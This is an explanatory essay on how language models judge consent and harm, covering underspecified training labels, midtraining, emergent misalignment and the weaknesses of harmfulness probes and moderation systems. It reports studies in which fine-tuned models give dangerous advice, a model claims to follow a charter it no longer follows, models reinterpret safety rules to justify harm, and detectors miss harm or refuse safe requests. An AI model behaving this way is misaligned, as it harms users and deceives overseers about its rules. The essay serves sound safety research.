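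Averages can hide a lot of disagreement, but here the models' side is clear. With an average of 2.42, at most about 36% of their answers can have been above 4. That would require every one of those answers to be a 5 and all the others a 1:

0.355 × 5 + 0.645 × 1 = 2.42.

The human average is less conclusive. It could come from 24% of people choosing 7 and everyone else choosing 4, so it doesn't show that most people answered on the yes side of the scale.

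The company could lower the line to 2.25 for the models, which would put both of their averages on the same side as people's, but it would know to do this only because Sommers had already asked people about Steve. In another of Arbel's experiments, a seller promises a customer no fees, and the customer later discovers a $2.99 fee authorised only in the fine print. The models' average consent rating in that case fell about midway between the ratings of ordinary people and those of legally trained people, who saw less consent. Adding two points to every model rating would roughly correct the ratings for Steve's story but probably make those for the fee case less accurate.

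Models also disagree about where a concept's boundary lies, even when they have the same written rule. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trained language models on old Polish texts, had five other models judge 301 passages for prejudice. The most lenient flagged 6.3% of them and the strictest 39.9%. Replacing the most lenient judge with the strictest would look like a surge in prejudice, even though the passages and the rule had stayed the same.

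### Did the models learn the concept or the experiment?

Arbel concludes too quickly that the models must have absorbed ordinary people's reasoning. Arbel says legal doctrine would predict the opposite order, but the distinction between fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement predicts the same order as ordinary people's judgements, and lawyers have written about it at length. Sommers also published Steve's story and its result in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2020, so some of the models may well have trained on it. A fresh session stops a model from comparing the two versions, but doesn't remove what it learned in training.

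Changing the material can expose this problem. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran famous psychology experiments on models with both textbook and invented material. In one experiment, several scripted participants all give the same wrong answer before the model replies. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt presented this as a routine task. When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed them 83% of the time with the textbook material and 39% with the invented version. Llama 3.3 70B, when told the experiment's name and instructed to be agreeable, followed them 46% of the time with the textbook material and 4% with the invented version. These results don't prove that Arbel's models were remembering Sommers, but they show how much a familiar experiment can distort a replication.

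A small change in wording can shift people's moral judgements while barely shifting a model's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to rate the morality of briefly described acts, with negative numbers for wrong ones. People gave −2.94 to cutting off a village elder's beard "to shame him" and 0.48 to cutting it off "to shave him". GPT-4o mini gave −3.90 and −3.82. It was a small model even then, and newer ones may well rate the two acts differently.

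Researchers could do the same with Steve, replacing the bicycle and camera with less familiar goods and adding that he told the salesperson any toy would do. People would presumably be more likely to say he consented to the substitution. A model that had learned the concept should change its judgement in the same direction, while one that had mostly learned the published result might not.

### Tests of medical, sexual and data consent

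Newer tests cover more realistic cases, but they don't all measure judgements of consent. *CardioBench* (2026), a benchmark of heart-care tasks, includes multiple-choice questions on clinical ethics. Models averaged 17.3% on them, below the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. It seems wise to have experts check the answer key before drawing conclusions about the models, as *CardioBench* recommends. In its conversation tasks, a warm, fluent reply may earn a good overall rating even if it leaves out the alternatives or warning signs that a patient needs for informed consent.

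*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses medical dilemmas in which either choice is defensible, so it doesn't need an answer key. This is a sensible way to compare a model's values with doctors', but it can't show whether a model recognises plainly invalid consent.

*Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) has a category called "Consent & Autonomy". In one prompt, a user asks how a character could pressure their spouse into an open marriage. A model that helps without any warning gets the lowest score, and refusing is the ideal answer. This tests whether the model will assist with pressure, not whether it can distinguish consent given under pressure from consent given freely, and a model that refused every question about marriage would do very well.

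Researchers have studied consent to data sharing in more detail. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users about who should be able to see chatbot conversations. Informed consent and anonymisation changed what they found acceptable, but who received the conversations made no significant difference. *PrivacySIM* (2026) tests whether models can predict individual users' privacy choices, using data from five earlier studies. In one of those studies, as in the condom and bicycle cases, consent to one thing did not extend to another. People's acceptance of sharing mental-health information depended strongly on consent, but it dropped sharply if the recipient would store the information or pass it on.

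The answer key in such tests usually comes from statutes or a crowd's average answer. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) argues that such general norms are not enough for a model that decides on behalf of one particular user.

### Which standard should a model follow?

The best argument for following ordinary usage is that people can't easily obey, or rely on, a rule that departs from what they would guess. When the jury at Bill Cosby's second trial for sexual assault asked for the legal definition of consent, the judge told them to decide what it meant to them. Some legal questions are also directly about ordinary understanding, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer, so a good estimate of lay judgement answers much of the question.

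Legal doctrine has the advantage that people can read it, argue about it and appeal against it. It can also set a stricter standard where mistakes do serious harm. Most people accept Marvin's impulsive yes as consent, but the rules of informed consent still require his surgeon to explain the risks, which protects patients who wouldn't have asked. But the law varies between places and can be badly wrong, as English law was about rape within marriage.

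A moral account gives grounds to criticise both the public's judgements and the law. Bioethicists such as DeGrazia and Millum ground the duty to obtain consent in respect for autonomy, meaning a person's authority over their own life. Sommers argues that ordinary usage is seriously flawed by that standard, because it fixes in advance which facts count. It protects Brett from a lie about his ears, which he hardly cares about, and much less from a lie about the reason he came. But moral accounts conflict. If every deal-breaking lie defeats consent, then someone who lies about their college to get a date to sleep with them has had sex without consent. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, and others take it as proof that the principle is wrong.

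The choice should depend on how the verdict will be used. A model that predicts how a jury will react should follow ordinary usage, including the disagreement within it. A model that helps a hospital check its consent forms should treat the legal requirements as a minimum, whatever the public would accept. Neither standard gives much weight to what Steve or Brett individually cares about. But an assistant that shops for Steve can tell him that the order won't earn any points and ask whether he still wants the toy, without settling the philosophical question.

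## Why training examples leave a boundary open

Developers usually teach a model their standard for harm or consent by labelling examples, and training then finds a rule that reproduces the labels. Often several rules would reproduce them equally well, which is called underspecification. These rules disagree only about cases unlike the examples, so developers may not notice that the model has learned the wrong one until such cases turn up.

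### Two empty cells

Imagine a platform that trains a harm detector on 1,000 messages. By accident, all the harmful ones use hostile wording and all the harmless ones are polite:

| | Hostile wording | Polite wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 messages | none |
| Harmless | none | 500 messages |

One empty cell would hold polite threats, such as a courteous note that mentions where someone's children go to school. The other would hold harmless hostility, such as friends insulting each other over a video game.

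If the detector goes by these two features alone, it needs a verdict for each of the four cells. The labels fix two verdicts and leave two free, so four rules classify all 1,000 messages correctly:

| Rule | Polite threat | Friendly insult |
|---|---|---|
| Flag harmful messages | flag | allow |
| Flag hostile wording | allow | flag |
| Flag messages that are both | allow | allow |
| Flag messages that are either | flag | flag |

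The developers meant the first rule. For them, hostile wording is a spurious feature, one that accompanies harm in the training data but isn't part of what harm means. But the labels fit the other three rules equally well. Another million messages from the same two cells wouldn't distinguish the rules. Nor would testing on held-out messages, because these come from the same source and all four rules would score 100%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) makes the general point that machine learning models that do equally well on data like their training data can behave very differently on other data.

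The number of rules that fit the training examples grows quickly with the number of features. If *k* yes-or-no features always agree in training, the examples cover only two of the 2^*k* possible combinations, so 2^(2^*k* − 2) rules fit them. That is 4 rules for two features, 64 for three and over a billion for five. Real features rarely agree perfectly, and the examples where they differ eliminate many of these rules.

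Developers need examples from the empty cells to narrow the choice of rule. One polite threat labelled harmful eliminates the second and third rules, and one friendly insult labelled harmless eliminates the fourth. But a learner may treat a few exceptions as labelling mistakes. If 990 of the 1,000 messages follow the usual pattern, a rule that flags hostile wording is still right 99% of the time.

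The detector will make more errors when polite threats begin to arrive after launch. This is covariate shift rather than boundary drift, because the boundary was in the wrong place from the start.

### What fills the empty cells

One influence is how strongly each feature shows up in the input. Let a detector compute the score *w*₁*h* + *w*₂*s* and flag a message if the score is positive. Here *h* is +1 for harmful messages and −1 for harmless ones. Hostility leaves a bigger trace in the text, so *s* is +2 for hostile messages and −2 for polite ones. Standard training starts both weights at zero and repeatedly adjusts each in proportion to the size of its feature. Since the features always agree, *w*₂ stays at exactly twice *w*₁. A polite threat then scores

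*w*₁ × 1 + 2*w*₁ × (−2) = −3*w*₁,

and the detector lets it through. If *s* had been ±0.5 instead, the score would have been +0.75*w*₁, and the detector would have caught it. The labels are the same in both cases.

Something similar happens when developers train a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes how the model learns to favor a style that merely accompanies better content. If the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones in average style, the model starts learning the style at the first training step. Even without such a difference, it can learn the style if style is correlated with content across the pairs. According to *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), the result also depends more on arbitrary and random factors when the task is more underspecified.

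Learners also tend to favour simple rules, which may be right for some new cases and wrong for others. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe a test of Gopher, an early language model from DeepMind. They showed it ten worked algebra problems, each with two unknowns, in which the solver asked for the unknown values before answering. Gopher then handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none it still asked questions such as "What's 6?". The examples fitted both the rule "ask about whatever is unknown" and the rule "always ask something first".

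### The influence of earlier training

A language model's earlier training can determine how it generalizes from a developer's examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same cheese preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

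Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that this influence can be fragile. In their invented task, a model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both groups then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the charter group followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit group chose profit 92%.

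The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the opposite motive. The charter group now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit group chose profit 46% of the time. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so only the 164 distinguished between them at that stage. A few such examples can be useful if developers choose them carefully, but could do a lot of damage if they are labelling mistakes. The changed charter model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking a model what rule it follows may not reveal what determines its choices.

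Written descriptions can also partly cover cases that the examples leave out. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used examples that demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Training on charter documents beforehand raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. OpenAI reports early negative results with a related method in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, where the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason.

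Explaining why a rule exists may help a model apply it as intended. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that a model trained on five safety rules alone sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. The rate of such misuse was 20%, compared with 12% when the training documents added more detailed rules and 2% when they explained the reasons behind the original five.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

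In the ship experiments, researchers controlled what the models had learned beforehand. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how ordinary models interpret ambiguous evidence about a person's values. The researchers showed each model a series of one user's choices between AI assistants and asked it to predict the next choice. The models' weights did not change, so they learned about the user only from the prompt.

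In the series, a deep value always came with a shallow preference. For instance, a user might always pick a legal assistant that avoids causing harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past mistakes and gives few updates. The test question swapped the pairings, so the user had to choose between avoiding harm with few updates and correcting mistakes with frequent ones. The deep value generalisation rate is the share of predictions in which the model expected the user to follow the deep value rather than the shallow preference, which here means the first choice. Random guessing would give 0.5.

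The researchers described deep values as things people want to want when they reflect, and shallow preferences as things they happen to want. They used eleven values, including honesty, justice and respect for tradition, and 20 shallow preferences. They built 400 combinations of these across eight settings, such as healthcare and finance, and asked each model 12,000 test questions.

The average rate was 0.30, and all nine models scored below 0.5. On a smaller set of questions, the researchers also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning and telling the models to go by the user's underlying values:

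| Model | Plain question | Told to follow values | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

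Overall, the instruction raised the rate to 0.33, while step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because the models' written reasoning often mentioned the shallow features. Larger models did slightly worse on average, although they did better in two of the five pairs compared. The user's preferred value mattered more, with a rate of 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, meaning concern for everyone's welfare.

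The researchers checked their materials with people in three ways. Raters could distinguish the values from the 20 chosen shallow preferences with 91% accuracy, excluding undecided answers. When people knew which value a user preferred, they predicted the matching choice in 91% of 200 trials. When they knew which value and preference each option was meant to express, they matched the descriptions to the options in 98% of 210 trials. Models did about as well on the last two tasks, at 95% and 99%. The models could evidently recognise a value once someone had named it, so their difficulty seems to be inferring it from a series of choices.

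### Is following the shallow preference a mistake?

With the plain question, it may not be. Compare two explanations of the user's choices: that they care about avoiding harm, and that they like frequent updates. By Bayes' rule,

P(value | choices) / P(preference | choices) = [P(choices | value) / P(choices | preference)] × [P(value) / P(preference)].

Both explanations predict the choices equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1. The answer therefore depends entirely on how plausible each explanation was beforehand, and more choices of the same kind should not change it. The results fit this well, since the rate stayed at 0.30 or 0.31 however many examples the models were given.

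The benchmark may therefore mainly measure what models assume about people before seeing any evidence. A model could reasonably assume that the shallow preference matters, because many people like frequent updates, whereas it would be odd to care so consistently about avoiding harm over correcting mistakes. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based prediction isn't always the reasonable one, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw rates. Nobody gave people the main test, so it is unclear whether they would score higher than models.

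When the researchers explicitly told the models to follow the user's underlying values whenever these conflicted with shallow preferences, the models still followed the shallow preferences about two-thirds of the time. This is a failure to do the task, whether or not the same behavior counts as a failure without the instruction.

An assistant that acts on its predictions should also consider how bad each mistake would be. Too few updates would annoy the user, but carelessness about harm could do much more damage. The benchmark forced a choice, but in a real conversation the assistant could ask the user which matters more. The newest of the nine models came out in April 2025, and results for later ones don't seem to have been published, so current models may behave differently.

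### How fine-tuning changes a learned boundary

Even if a model has learned a good boundary, further training can change it. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained unmentioned security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as dangerous advice, 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the fine-tuning. For GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%.

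The effect did not appear when users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for example to use in teaching. A natural explanation is underspecification, since the original examples fit both "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests", and an innocent purpose rules out the second. The broader rule may also be easier to learn. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) cite Soligo and others, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

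These results show a change in the models' behavior, but not necessarily in what they classify as harmful. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a shift in the boundary, because they gave the same moral dilemmas to models with and without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned seven models on about 140 personality-questionnaire answers chosen to express manipulative, narcissistic and callous attitudes. None of the dilemmas appeared in the training data.

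| Type of dilemma | Harmful act endorsed, original models | Harmful act endorsed, fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| The harm isn't justified even by its results | 22.3% | 44.3% |
| The harm serves a greater good | 49.6% | 71.9% |

The dilemmas stayed the same while the verdicts changed, so the boundary between acts the models endorse and acts they reject has moved. Endorsement rose by 22 percentage points in both rows. That looks more like a generally lower threshold for doing harm than like greater concern for good results, which should have raised endorsement mainly in the second row. A model may still endorse an act that it would label harmful if asked, so researchers would also have to ask for that label to find out whether the category of harm itself had moved.

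### How far the change spreads

The change is stronger for some prompts than for others. Li, Dai and colleagues took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how close each was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. This probably overstates the link for individual prompts, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

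Superficial features of the data also matter. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but that this was largely due to differences in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Anyone who fine-tunes a model should therefore test its judgements on cases that resemble the new data in both format and subject.

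Predicting the effects in advance would be better still. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) compares ways to do this by testing whether the similarity between a model's representations of two values predicts how much training on one affects the other.

The number of bad examples needed to move a boundary depends on the rest of the data. Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and others in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. In the ship experiment, 2% was enough to change most of the charter model's decisions. The two experiments used different tasks and models, but their remaining examples also differed. Secure code is evidence against a general rule of harming the user, while the ambiguous ship examples were consistent with both motives. A developer worried about a few mislabelled threats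 should therefore check how many correctly labelled messages of the same kind the training set contains, since thousands of clear cases of other kinds may do nothing to offset the mislabelled ones.

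## Harm detectors on unfamiliar requests

A harm detector can start to fail without any change in its boundary, simply because people send it requests unlike the ones it learned from. Researchers have studied this closely with probes, the simple classifiers that read a language model's activations. On familiar requests, harmfulness probes are almost always right. On unfamiliar ones, some miss nearly every harmful request, while others do fairly well. (In these tests, a request is harmful if the dataset's makers labelled it so, which sets aside the disputes about what harm is.)

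### How a harmfulness probe works

To build a harmfulness probe, a researcher feeds requests labelled harmful or harmless to a language model, whose own weights stay fixed, and records the activations at one layer. These usually come from the last token (a word or piece of a word), because by then the model has processed the whole request. Training then finds the probe's weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*. The probe flags a request with activations *x* when its score, *w · x + b*, is above zero. The weights define a concept direction, and a request scores higher the further its activations lie along it.

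Probes are attractive because they are fast. In one setup timed in *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), processing a prompt took about 1.2% as long as generating a reply and having a separate model judge it.

The usual test is to hold back some of the labelled requests, train the probe on the rest, and see how many of the held-back requests it classifies correctly. A harder test uses requests from a different dataset, which other people collected for another purpose and which are often written in a different style.

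### High scores that don't carry over

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) ran both tests on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

| Test requests | Right answer | Share the probes got right |
|---|---|---|
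| Held back from the training datasets | mixed | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly | harmless | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench | harmful | 0–30.5% |
| AdvBench | harmful | 0.4–43.4% |

Larger models did not improve detection. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval detected 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench with Llama 3.1 8B and 13% with the 70B version.

The probes classified most unfamiliar requests as harmless, regardless of content. One likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to flag questions would do almost perfectly on the held-back requests. It would miss most of HarmBench and AdvBench, which are largely instructions, and flag some of the harmless questions in Dolly. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they found that the probes relied heavily on the form of a request.

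Naive Bayes classifiers trained on the same data as the probes got 84% to 100% of the held-back requests right, and usually more than 95%, even though they only count words and short phrases. The probes might still have learned more than word patterns, but a high score on familiar data can't show that they did.

Next, they had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful requests while keeping the form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless sentences as harmful. When GPT-4o then reworded the sentences to change their form as well, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Some of that improvement may have come from better English, since odd phrasing like "make a bread" could itself confuse a classifier. But the training data contained few if any harmless requests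 in the same form as the harmful ones, so training did not teach the probes to ignore the form. The training data for the harm detector in the earlier example similarly lacked friendly insults.

The models did much better than their probes. When the researchers asked three of them directly whether a request was safe, they classified at least 96.5% of HarmBench and 99.8% of the harmless requests correctly. The models could evidently tell these requests apart using information that the probes had missed. However, the researchers reported these direct answers only for the ordinary datasets, not for the altered sentences, which were the hardest test for the probes.

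### Missed harm and false alarms

A detector can miss harm that doesn't look typical, such as a polite threat. The probes' low scores on HarmBench are failures of this kind. A detector can also flag harmless requests that resemble harm. To test for this, Wang and colleagues used the safe half of XSTest, a set of harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that contain alarming words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Schwarz's probe also flagged legitimate requests on dangerous topics.

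Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, a detector has to rank harmful cases above harmless ones more reliably. Researchers often measure ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both kinds of mistake in five openly available moderation systems. Their harmful cases were hateful statements without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. Their harmless ones looked like hate but weren't, for instance because they quoted a hateful remark in order to condemn it. The English results were:

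| System | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

A keyword list gives no score to rank by, so its last figure is the average of the percentages it classified correctly in each group. That average is (47.3% + 39.3%) / 2 = 43.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

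PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard rank the cases about equally well, but PolyGuard flags more than twice as many harmless ones and misses almost no hate. Most of that difference comes from the threshold each system uses to flag a case. Comparing only their false alarms or only their misses would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference in how well they tell hateful cases from harmless ones.

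These rates are probably higher than chatbot users would experience, because the test cases are deliberately difficult and the three larger systems were built to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Flagging a message also differs from refusing to answer it. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, refused 6% of the safe XSTest questions. If an operator screened requests to that model with a probe like those of Wang and colleagues, the probe would cause most of the unnecessary refusals on such questions.

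### Evidence that probes learn more than wording

Li and colleagues audited probes on four families of models and got more encouraging results. In one test, they trained probes on four of six categories of harm and tried them on the other two. The probes met the passing threshold, an AUROC of at least 0.75, in the families tested. In another test, on requests from an outside dataset with its own labels, probes reached 0.873 to 0.886, while a classifier based on word counts reached 0.607. Word counts had rivalled probes on familiar data in the earlier study, so this gap on unfamiliar data is good evidence that the probes had learned more than vocabulary.

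The audit provides much less evidence about false alarms. The researchers planned to try the probes on eight collections of natural or difficult requests, but four, including XSTest, failed to load.

The probes also did no better than chance on requests that mixed English with another language, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.55. Retraining them on ten languages changed the average AUROC from 0.503 to 0.497. Mixing languages may not be the main cause of the low scores, though, because the probes did about as badly on the items listed as English.

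Some of the audit's own data contained spurious features. In one set of prompts, the item numbers correlated with the labels, so a probe could have done well partly by using the numbers. The researchers corrected this in a later study. At an earlier stage, a programming error replaced the training examples with placeholder text, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting it.

A probe that detects harmful requests may not predict harmful behaviour, because the model may refuse those requests. When a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, a probe for harmful requests gave a score of 0.998. A second probe, trained to predict an unsafe reply, gave 0.069, and the model refused. Across many requests, this second kind of probe reached an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 on the other three models, measured against other models' verdicts. An operator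 has to decide which of the two a probe should detect, because flagging every harmful request would include many that the model would have refused anyway.

### One direction for many kinds of harm

If models represent all kinds of harm similarly, a probe trained on some kinds should work on the rest. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for such a common representation in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate, using ten harmful prompts for each and ten harmless ones from Alpaca.

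To find out how many distinct directions the 55 probes contained, they applied singular value decomposition. This method finds the single direction that accounts for most of the probes' weights, then the best direction for what remains, and so on. Each direction has a singular value σ that measures its importance. The researchers looked for the smallest number *m* such that

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95.

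At all but one layer, *m* was 1, so a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total.

This might be a general direction for harm, but all 55 probes compared their harmful prompts with Alpaca prompts, so part of what they share could be a direction for "unlike Alpaca". The word scores raise the same doubt, because the weapons probe gave "terrorism" a high score but "the" an even higher one. Harm also extends beyond a single direction, since new probes could still separate harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy after the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations.

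The probes were right about 90% of the time on familiar data. To test them on unfamiliar data, the researchers used 100 HarmBench requests and 100 school maths problems, and took the highest of the 55 probe scores for each. Maths problems should be easy to tell from harmful requests, yet average accuracy fell to 65%, or 60% when the probes read activations from a different part of the model. Calling everything harmless would have scored 50%.

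Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, identified a small set of parameters that help a model produce one kind of harmful reply. Disabling them also reduced other kinds, which suggests that the model uses some of the same parameters for all of them. But the altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. The shared parameters therefore seem to help produce harmful replies rather than recognise harmful requests, so they don't guarantee that a probe for one kind of harm will detect another. The altered models also refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

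### Why the tests disagree

Differences in training data probably explain a good deal. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, with at most 500 requests from each, so a probe could have learned to detect any difference in style between the two datasets instead of harm. The software behind the 2026 audit could draw harmful examples from four collections and harmless ones from Alpaca and XSTest, although Li and colleagues no longer have a record of the exact mix. With several sources, fewer accidental features separate the two groups, and including safe XSTest questions would make a probe less likely to classify a request as harmful just because it contains an alarming word. The audit's test with new categories was also easier in one respect, since requests involving a new kind of harm can be written in a familiar style.

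The choice of layer has a less consistent effect. Shah and colleagues found that their Llama probes detected HarmBench requests best at the middle layers and tended to classify them as harmless near the first and last layers. Wang and colleagues mostly used the last layer and got poor results, but switching to the middle layer did not reliably help. Detection of AdvBench requests rose only from 34% to 38% on a small Gemma model and from 43% to 46% on a Qwen model, and it fell from 42% to 32% on Llama 3.1 8B.

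The choice of metric could explain much more. Accuracy depends on the threshold, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe flags scores above 0, and gives every unfamiliar harmful request a score of −1 and every unfamiliar harmless one a score of −3. It flags none of the harmful requests, but its AUROC is 1 because they all score higher than the harmless ones.

The most extreme result in the 2025 study could have a similar explanation. After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model flagged none of the HarmBench requests and 10.2% of the harmless Dolly requests, so those Dolly requests must have scored higher than every HarmBench request. If the other 89.8% all scored lower, the AUROC would be 0.898, slightly above the audit's scores on outside data. The AUROC could also be far lower, and it can't be determined from the reported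 accuracy figures. This matters in practice because an operator could correct a bad threshold using a small labelled sample of the new requests, whereas a probe that ranks requests badly needs retraining.

### Does behaviour travel better than vocabulary?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that detectors both miss harm and raise false alarms because they judge a message by its words instead of by what it does. In their main example, someone tells a 13-year-old not to mention "our chats" to their mum. The message may be part of grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, but it is harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. The words are the same in both cases, so a detector needs to consider the sender and the rest of the conversation to tell them apart.

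A detector that looks for behaviour, such as asking for secrecy, demanding money or isolating someone, should work more evenly across languages than a list of words. People ask children to keep secrets in every language, but the phrases they use differ. A word list built in English would miss most of those phrases, and might also flag dialect words that speakers use affectionately.

The argument is plausible but largely untested, and Sabadin and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. They tested how well existing detectors work on hate speech in eleven languages, including Hindi written in Latin letters, but nobody seems to have built the sets of matched cases needed to test the argument on grooming, coercion or scams. The researchers also have ties to a company that builds moderation systems.

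The keyword list missed all of the Arabic hate, so the fact that it flagged only 4.3% of harmless Arabic cases does not show that it is fair to Arabic speakers. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% of the hate in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in romanised Hindi. Its false-alarm rates differed much less, at 26.2%, 28.7% and 19.9% respectively.

Even if a detector were equally accurate in every language, its measured error rates would differ somewhat between the best and worst languages. With ten languages, 100 cases in each and a true error rate of 10% throughout, chance alone produces an average gap of 9.2 percentage points. The gap in missed hate is far too large to be explained by chance.

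Larger detectors ranked cases better in most of the languages. In nine of the eleven, the average AUROC was 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for both larger models, but in Arabic and romanised Hindi none of the three exceeded 0.59. Native speakers judged the same cases with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across the groups) of 86% in Arabic and 92% in romanised Hindi, so the cases are clear enough for people to judge. The performance of current detectors therefore depends heavily on the language. A detector for behaviour would also need good Arabic examples to recognise, for instance, a request for secrecy written in Arabic.

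### A shared direction with adjustments

A direction learned in one context can fail in another for two reasons. The probe may have picked up a spurious feature, such as a style of phrasing, or the model may encode the concept differently in the two contexts. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a method that tries to deal with both problems. Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE) learns one direction that all contexts share, plus an adjustment for each context.

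A context might be a dataset, a style of request or the group that a statement is about, and each training example carries a label for its context. Let *h* be the list of activations, *u* the shared direction and *r*ₖ the adjustment for context *k*, which the researchers call a residual. Training finds a raw direction *w*ₖ for each context and removes the part that lies along *u*:

*w*ₖ − (*w*ₖ · *u*) *u*.

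The remainder is at right angles to the shared direction *u*, so it doesn't repeat what *u* already measures. Scaling it to length 1, the same length as *u*, gives the residual *r*ₖ.

CARE can then score a request in two ways:

shared score: *s* = *u* · *h* + *b*₁
combined score: *c* = *u* · *h* + *r*ₖ · *h* + *b*₂

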